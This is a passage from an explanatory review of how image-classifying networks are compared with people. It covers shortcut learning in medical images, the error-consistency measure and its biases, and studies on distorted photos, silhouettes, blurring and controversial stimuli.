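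To test whether the losses came from removing shortcuts or real signs of disease, Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where he had enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex are then almost useless for predicting who is ill, so shortcuts based on them stop helping, but real signs of disease remain useful. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect, so Sharma concludes that the original losses came from shortcuts. In PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset, removing age and sex had caused a loss of up to 0.09 before matching. The matched result for PAPILA rests on only 79 pairs, matched on age alone. The networks still detected glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80.

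Glaucoma is more common in older people, so using age to predict it can be defended. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age and treats the network's score as separate evidence from the eye would count age twice. PAPILA's healthy participants are also younger than its patients, so the link between age and disease in the data may not hold in a clinic.

Checking only the diagnoses can miss the problem. When Sharma trained one of the networks further on PAPILA, its AUC stayed the same, but the link between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes nearly doubled.

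## Whether networks and people make the same mistakes

Suppose a person and a network each classify 100 photographs and get 90 right. They might have made their ten mistakes on the same photographs or on completely different ones. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network sees pictures as people do, and comparing the mistakes picture by picture is a better test.

Comparing the mistakes of networks and people requires a correct answer that comes from neither. Researchers usually start with a clear photograph of a known object and distort it, so they know the correct answer even when nobody can recognise the object. People can therefore be wrong in these experiments, whereas the definition by Huang and colleagues always counts the human judge's answer as correct.

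### Error consistency

Two observers who are usually right will often agree by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that allows for this. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on a share $p_1p_2$ of the pictures and both wrong on a share $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The agreement to expect by chance is therefore

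$$p_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

The observed agreement $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both were in fact right or both were wrong. Error consistency compares the two:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The measure is 1 if the observers always succeed and fail together, and 0 if they succeed and fail together only as often as would be expected by chance. A negative value means they tend to fail on different pictures.

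Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 pictures and a person on 80. The table gives made-up results, with the numbers expected by chance in brackets.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 75 (72) | 15 (18) |
| Network wrong | 5 (8) | 5 (2) |

The expected agreement is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$ and the observed agreement is $0.75+0.05=0.80$, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.74}{1-0.74}\approx0.23.$$

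The network and the person both failed on five pictures, where chance would produce two.

The formula also counts pictures that both got right. Geirhos and colleagues still chose the name "error consistency" because people and networks are right on most pictures, so their few errors reveal the most about how they differ.

The measure ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person labels a picture of a dog "fox" and the network labels it "teapot", this counts as agreement because both are wrong.

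### Where the measure breaks down

If the network is right on every picture, then $p_1=1$, and the observed and expected agreement both equal $p_2$. Error consistency is then 0, whichever pictures the person gets wrong. If the person is also right on every picture, the formula divides zero by zero, so error consistency is undefined.

Unequal accuracies also limit how high $\kappa$ can be. In the example above, if the person had failed on all ten pictures that the network got wrong, the agreement would be 0.90 but $\kappa$ would be only 0.62, because the person would still have made ten other mistakes.

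Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that differences in accuracy can bias comparisons between people and networks. People tend to have similar accuracies, while networks can be much better or much worse, so one would expect a higher $\kappa$ between two people than between a person and a network, even before looking at which pictures each got wrong.

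Klein and colleagues prove that when two observers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other if the rest were independent. For example, a network would get a $\kappa$ of 0.3 by copying a person's result on 30% of the pictures and answering the rest independently. This also holds for networks of any accuracy if people are right exactly half the time. In practice, the researchers suggest using pictures on which accuracy is around 75% and not above 90%.

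They also recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, because $\kappa$ is a noisy measure. With 100 pictures, the 95% interval for the 0.23 above is roughly 0 to 0.46, using a standard approximation. With 1,000 pictures and the same proportions, it would be about 0.16 to 0.30.

Many published comparisons used far fewer trials and gave no confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues therefore reanalysed a well-known 2021 comparison in which people and 52 networks classified distorted photographs. The reanalysis supported the main finding that people were more consistent with one another than networks were with people. But each network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten networks for error consistency could have been second best.

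### Networks that outperform people on distorted pictures

Older studies of distorted photographs usually found that people did much better than networks. Many recent networks have trained on huge collections of web pictures, including blurred and grainy ones, so these distortions are no longer new to them. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six stranger distortions and tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 classes. The table shows accuracy averaged over five strengths of each distortion, with the best result from any model listed in the paper.

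| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures replace the tiles of the image | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Bent vertical lines replace the image | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Strips of the image and its colours shift sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| A checkerboard of bright and dark squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes cover the object | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
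| Small patches of other pictures cover the object | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

People and the best models did about equally well on the first three distortions, but the models did far better on the others. Li and colleagues suspect that models sometimes used bits of background still visible between the patches.

Error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (the main text gives 0 to 0.4). Older networks had a similar range, so the large gains in accuracy had not made the models' mistakes more like people's. Li and colleagues conclude that better performance now indicates less human-like vision.

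Part of that conclusion follows from how $\kappa$ is calculated. On the checkerboard pictures, a model that is right 98.6% of the time and a person who is right 53.1% cannot have a $\kappa$ above 0.03, even if the person fails on every picture the model gets wrong. Over all the distortions, the best model scored 67.5% and the average person 47.0%, which limits $\kappa$ to about 0.60.

Mixing easy and hard pictures has the opposite effect. If half the pictures in a set are lightly distorted and half heavily, a person and a network might each be right on 95% of the light half and 25% of the heavy half, with independent mistakes within each half. They would then agree on 76.5% of all the pictures. The formula gives an expected agreement of 52%, so $\kappa$ would be 0.51, even though they share only a difficulty with heavy distortion. Li and colleagues compared each model with a list of all the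 human answers, which covered pictures from nearly clear to nearly unrecognisable, so some of the consistency they measured probably arose this way.

### Comparing pictures that are equally hard for people

A fairer test compares people and networks on pictures of similar difficulty. The distortion settings can't be used to match difficulty, because nobody can say how much blur is equivalent to a given loss of contrast. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used human accuracy as the common scale instead. It applied this scale to the photographs and human answers from the 2021 comparison, which had 16 classes and four people for each strength of each distortion.

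They first convert each accuracy $a$ into $l=\ln\big(a/(1-a)\big)$, which spreads out values close to 100%. The difficulty of a distortion is then

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{d}-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar l_d$ is the average for the distorted pictures, $\bar l_{ud}$ is the average for undistorted ones and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted ones. The undistorted average was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowered everybody's accuracy to 75%, $l$ would be 1.10 and $\Delta$ would be about $-3.7$. At an accuracy of 50%, $\Delta$ would be about $-7.6$.

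A statistical method for finding clusters divided the results into four groups: pictures about as easy as undistorted ones, moderately hard pictures, very hard pictures and pictures on which people did no better than chance. The last group contained 11 of the 65 distorted conditions:

- contrast reduced to 1%
- the heaviest blur
- the two strongest filters that keep only fine detail
- the heaviest random noise
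- six strong settings of a distortion called "eidolon", which scrambles the parts of a picture.

Xu and colleagues exclude these 11 conditions when they compare networks with people. That is reasonable here, because people who are guessing have no pattern of mistakes for a network to share, but the same exclusion would be circular in a test of accuracy.

The researchers measured error consistency and how often two observers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On moderately hard pictures, people often made the same wrong choice, as if the distortion had made the object look like a specific other object. On very hard pictures, their mistakes had less in common. Agreement between people is therefore not a fixed standard, and Xu and colleagues divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement among people under the same distortion.

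They ranked 31 models from three families:

- Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture.
- Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and compare the patches with one another.
- Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from pictures paired with text.

| Difficulty for people | Most human-like mistakes | Least human-like mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
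| Very hard | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

A single ranking would not show this reversal. Under heavy blur and heavy noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely more on fine texture, which severe distortion destroys. But the families were also trained on different data, so their design may not be the cause.

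People's mistakes resembled one another more closely than any model's mistakes resembled people's. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, but their mistakes on moderately hard pictures were less like people's.

### Silhouettes

Current commercial models do better on this kind of test, but not consistently. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) studied how 45 models group the parts of a picture into wholes, which psychologists call Gestalt perception. In one task, the models had to assign each of 80 filled black silhouettes to one of 16 classes. Ten people had already classified the same silhouettes for an earlier study.

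The people were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 of the models scored higher. The average error consistency between two people was 0.489. Only four of those 34 models, the first four in the table, reached that level.

| Model | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
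| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.0% | 0.452 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 were nearly equally accurate, but Opus 4.6's mistakes were much more like people's. LLaVA-1.5, a far weaker model in general, was less accurate than people but more consistent with them than most of the models that were more accurate than people.

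These figures are imprecise because they come from only 80 silhouettes. GPT-5.4 Pro's 0.493 is practically the same as the human 0.489, and only about a dozen of the 34 models have a 95% interval for accuracy that lies entirely above the human average.

The human figure is also an average over pairs of people whose consistency ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine as a group, consistency ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. A slightly different set of 34 models was at least as consistent with the group as its least typical member. Most models were therefore less consistent with people than the average person was, but still within the range of individual people.

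A model that resembled people on one task often did not on another. Athreya and Malladi also asked models which of three colours or objects was the odd one out, and how many colours of dots a chart contained. Model rankings on the different tasks agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. So a model's result on silhouettes is weak evidence of whether it would group the marks on a chart as people do.

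### Giving the network a blurrier picture

Networks and people may make different mistakes partly because they receive different visual information. In the 2021 comparison, the networks received every pixel of each photograph, while people saw it for 200 milliseconds. The eye blurs fine detail, and the early stages of the visual system remove more of it at such short exposures.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, removed fine detail from the test pictures before giving them to networks, without retraining the networks. The table shows the results for a large version of CLIP. Imagen, an image-generating model adapted to classify pictures, previously held the record for error consistency.

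| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring the pictures closed more than half of the gap between CLIP and people. Consistency also rose with blur for most of the other networks, then fell as the blur became too strong. The researchers also had a program search for the filter that would make CLIP's mistakes most like people's. Like blurring, the filter it found mainly kept coarse detail, and it gave a consistency of 0.38. The program used the same pictures for the search and the test, so that figure may be slightly too high.

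Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, and the third row shows that CLIP does better than Imagen after the same treatment. This casts doubt on other researchers' suggestion that Imagen made human-like mistakes because it had learned to generate pictures and not just to classify them. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training more directly by using one network design and varying only the balance between learning to classify and learning what pictures look like. On six comparisons with people, including error consistency, a mixture always came closer to people than either kind of training alone. The training goal may therefore matter too, though not in the way Imagen's results had suggested.

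Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, which removes the limit that unequal accuracies place on $\kappa$. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the matched accuracy and not from CLIP using the same features as people. Wolff and colleagues argue that these two causes are hard to separate, because a network that is more accurate than people must use information that people do not.

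### Pictures on which two networks disagree

Measuring error consistency requires a correct label and enough mistakes to compare. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared networks with people without either. They started with random noise and changed it until two networks assigned the picture different classes, then asked people to classify it. A person cannot agree with both networks, so every answer is evidence against at least one of them. DeepXplore, the testing program by Pei and colleagues, also searches for disagreements between networks, but it treats the majority of the networks as right instead of asking people.

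In these early experiments with digits and tiny photographs, when only one network in a pair had been trained to resist adversarial changes, people tended to agree with that network. When both had been, people often could not recognise anything in the pictures. Such a picture shows that networks and people differ, but it is a poor test of where each puts the boundary between frogs and lions.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching only among pictures from an image-generating network. These pictures don't always look natural, but they contain object-like shapes. The researchers used four of the most attack-resistant ImageNet networks and eight classes, including "tailed frog", "lion" and "race car".

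For each pair of networks, they chose a class $A$ for the first and a class $B$ for the second. A program then tried to find a picture $x$ that maximised

$$f_1(A\mid x)\,f_2(B\mid x),$$

where $f_1(A\mid x)$ is the first network's score for $A$ and $f_2(B\mid x)$ is the second network's score for $B$. If both scores are 0.9, the product is 0.81. If they are 0.99 and 0.1, it is only about 0.1, so the program has to make both networks confident. There were six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes. With three pictures for each combination, this gave 1,008 pictures.

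Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture. They chose between the two networks' classes with no time limit and without knowing where the classes came from. The table shows how well each network predicted individual people's choices on the pictures the program had made using that network.

| Prediction from | Share of choices predicted |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
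| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The people were mostly not guessing. When a person said they were certain, the majority answer among the others matched theirs at least 92% of the time, but the networks still predicted it no better than chance. The networks also did no better than chance on pictures where all ten people agreed.

However, the design forces the networks' average to be 50%, because every choice matches exactly one of the two networks behind the picture, and each network was behind the same number of pictures. The experiment could still have shown that one network matched people's choices much better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's scores, and that network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices. In the real experiment, no network did much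 better than the others.

### Why these are not everyday error rates

If a program kept only pictures on which two networks disagree, the networks would match people's judgement on an average of 50% of them, even if each network disagreed with people about only one ordinary photograph in a million. The figure would be the same for two much worse networks, because it depends on how the researchers chose the pictures and not on how often the networks fail in use. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the four networks in this experiment match the label 71% to 80% of the time, although they have to choose among 1,000 classes.

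The comparison with people is also uneven, because the program searched for the weaknesses of particular networks. Nobody can run the same search on a person, who may have similar individual weaknesses.

Results from networks that played no part in making a picture are therefore more informative. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on pictures made with the other three, it predicted 64.6% to 72.0% of people's choices. They also tested 17 further attack-resistant networks on all the pictures. These agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. (The 85.0% to 86.8% is higher because it compares a person with a majority, which is steadier than another individual.)

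This gap of 14 percentage points is good evidence of a difference between these networks and people, because the study's design did not force it. But it does not measure the gap on everyday pictures. Two attack-resistant networks had disagreed about these pictures, and the 17 others had learned from the same kind of photographs in similar ways, so many of the pictures were probably hard for them too.

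Among the 17 networks, those that best resisted attacks did not agree better with people. Training against attacks directly controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs (4 brightness steps per pixel for the four networks used to make the pictures). Invariance examples show that resistant networks can also give the same answer despite changes that people notice.

### Whether networks should share people's mistakes

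A network used as a scientific model of human vision has to explain human mistakes too, so one that is right when people are wrong is a worse model. The same applies to a network that stands in for human viewers. Athreya and Malladi mention programs that screen chart designs on people's behalf. If readers would confuse two colours on a chart, such a program has to confuse them too to be useful.

Most users want the right answer, so someone sorting photographs would be worse off with a network that raised error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37 but lost 6 percentage points of accuracy. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest consistency that any network could reach at each level of accuracy in the 2021 comparison. This limit peaked at 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and fell to zero as accuracy approached 100%.

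Even if people set the standard, there is no reason for networks to copy these mistakes, because people made them without a proper look, seeing each distorted photograph for only 200 milliseconds.

Shared mistakes are a real disadvantage when a person and a network check each other's work. If each is wrong on a share $q$ of the cases, both are wrong on a share

$$q^2+\kappa\,q(1-q).$$

Suppose a doctor and a network each misread 10% of scans. If their mistakes are independent, they both misread 1% of scans. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, they both misread 5.5%. If $\kappa$ is 1, they misread the same 10%, so the second opinion adds nothing.

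The best argument for preferring human-like mistakes is that people can predict them more easily. Xu and colleagues argue that people find such failures more acceptable because human vision has similar limits. A driver expects a camera to work poorly in thick fog and can take over, but has no reason to expect a faint pattern on a road sign to cause an error.

This is plausible, but the study by Xu and colleagues compared the mistakes of networks and people. It did not test whether anyone could predict the networks' failures or trusted the networks more as a result. People can also learn to predict mistakes they would never make themselves. For example, users who know that a network always fails when a lamp flickers can predict those failures.

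Predicting when a network will fail is also different from noticing that it has failed. A person checking a network's answers will easily notice when it calls a dog a teapot. But if it calls a dog a fox because the dog looks like one, the person is likely to make the same mistake and accept the answer.
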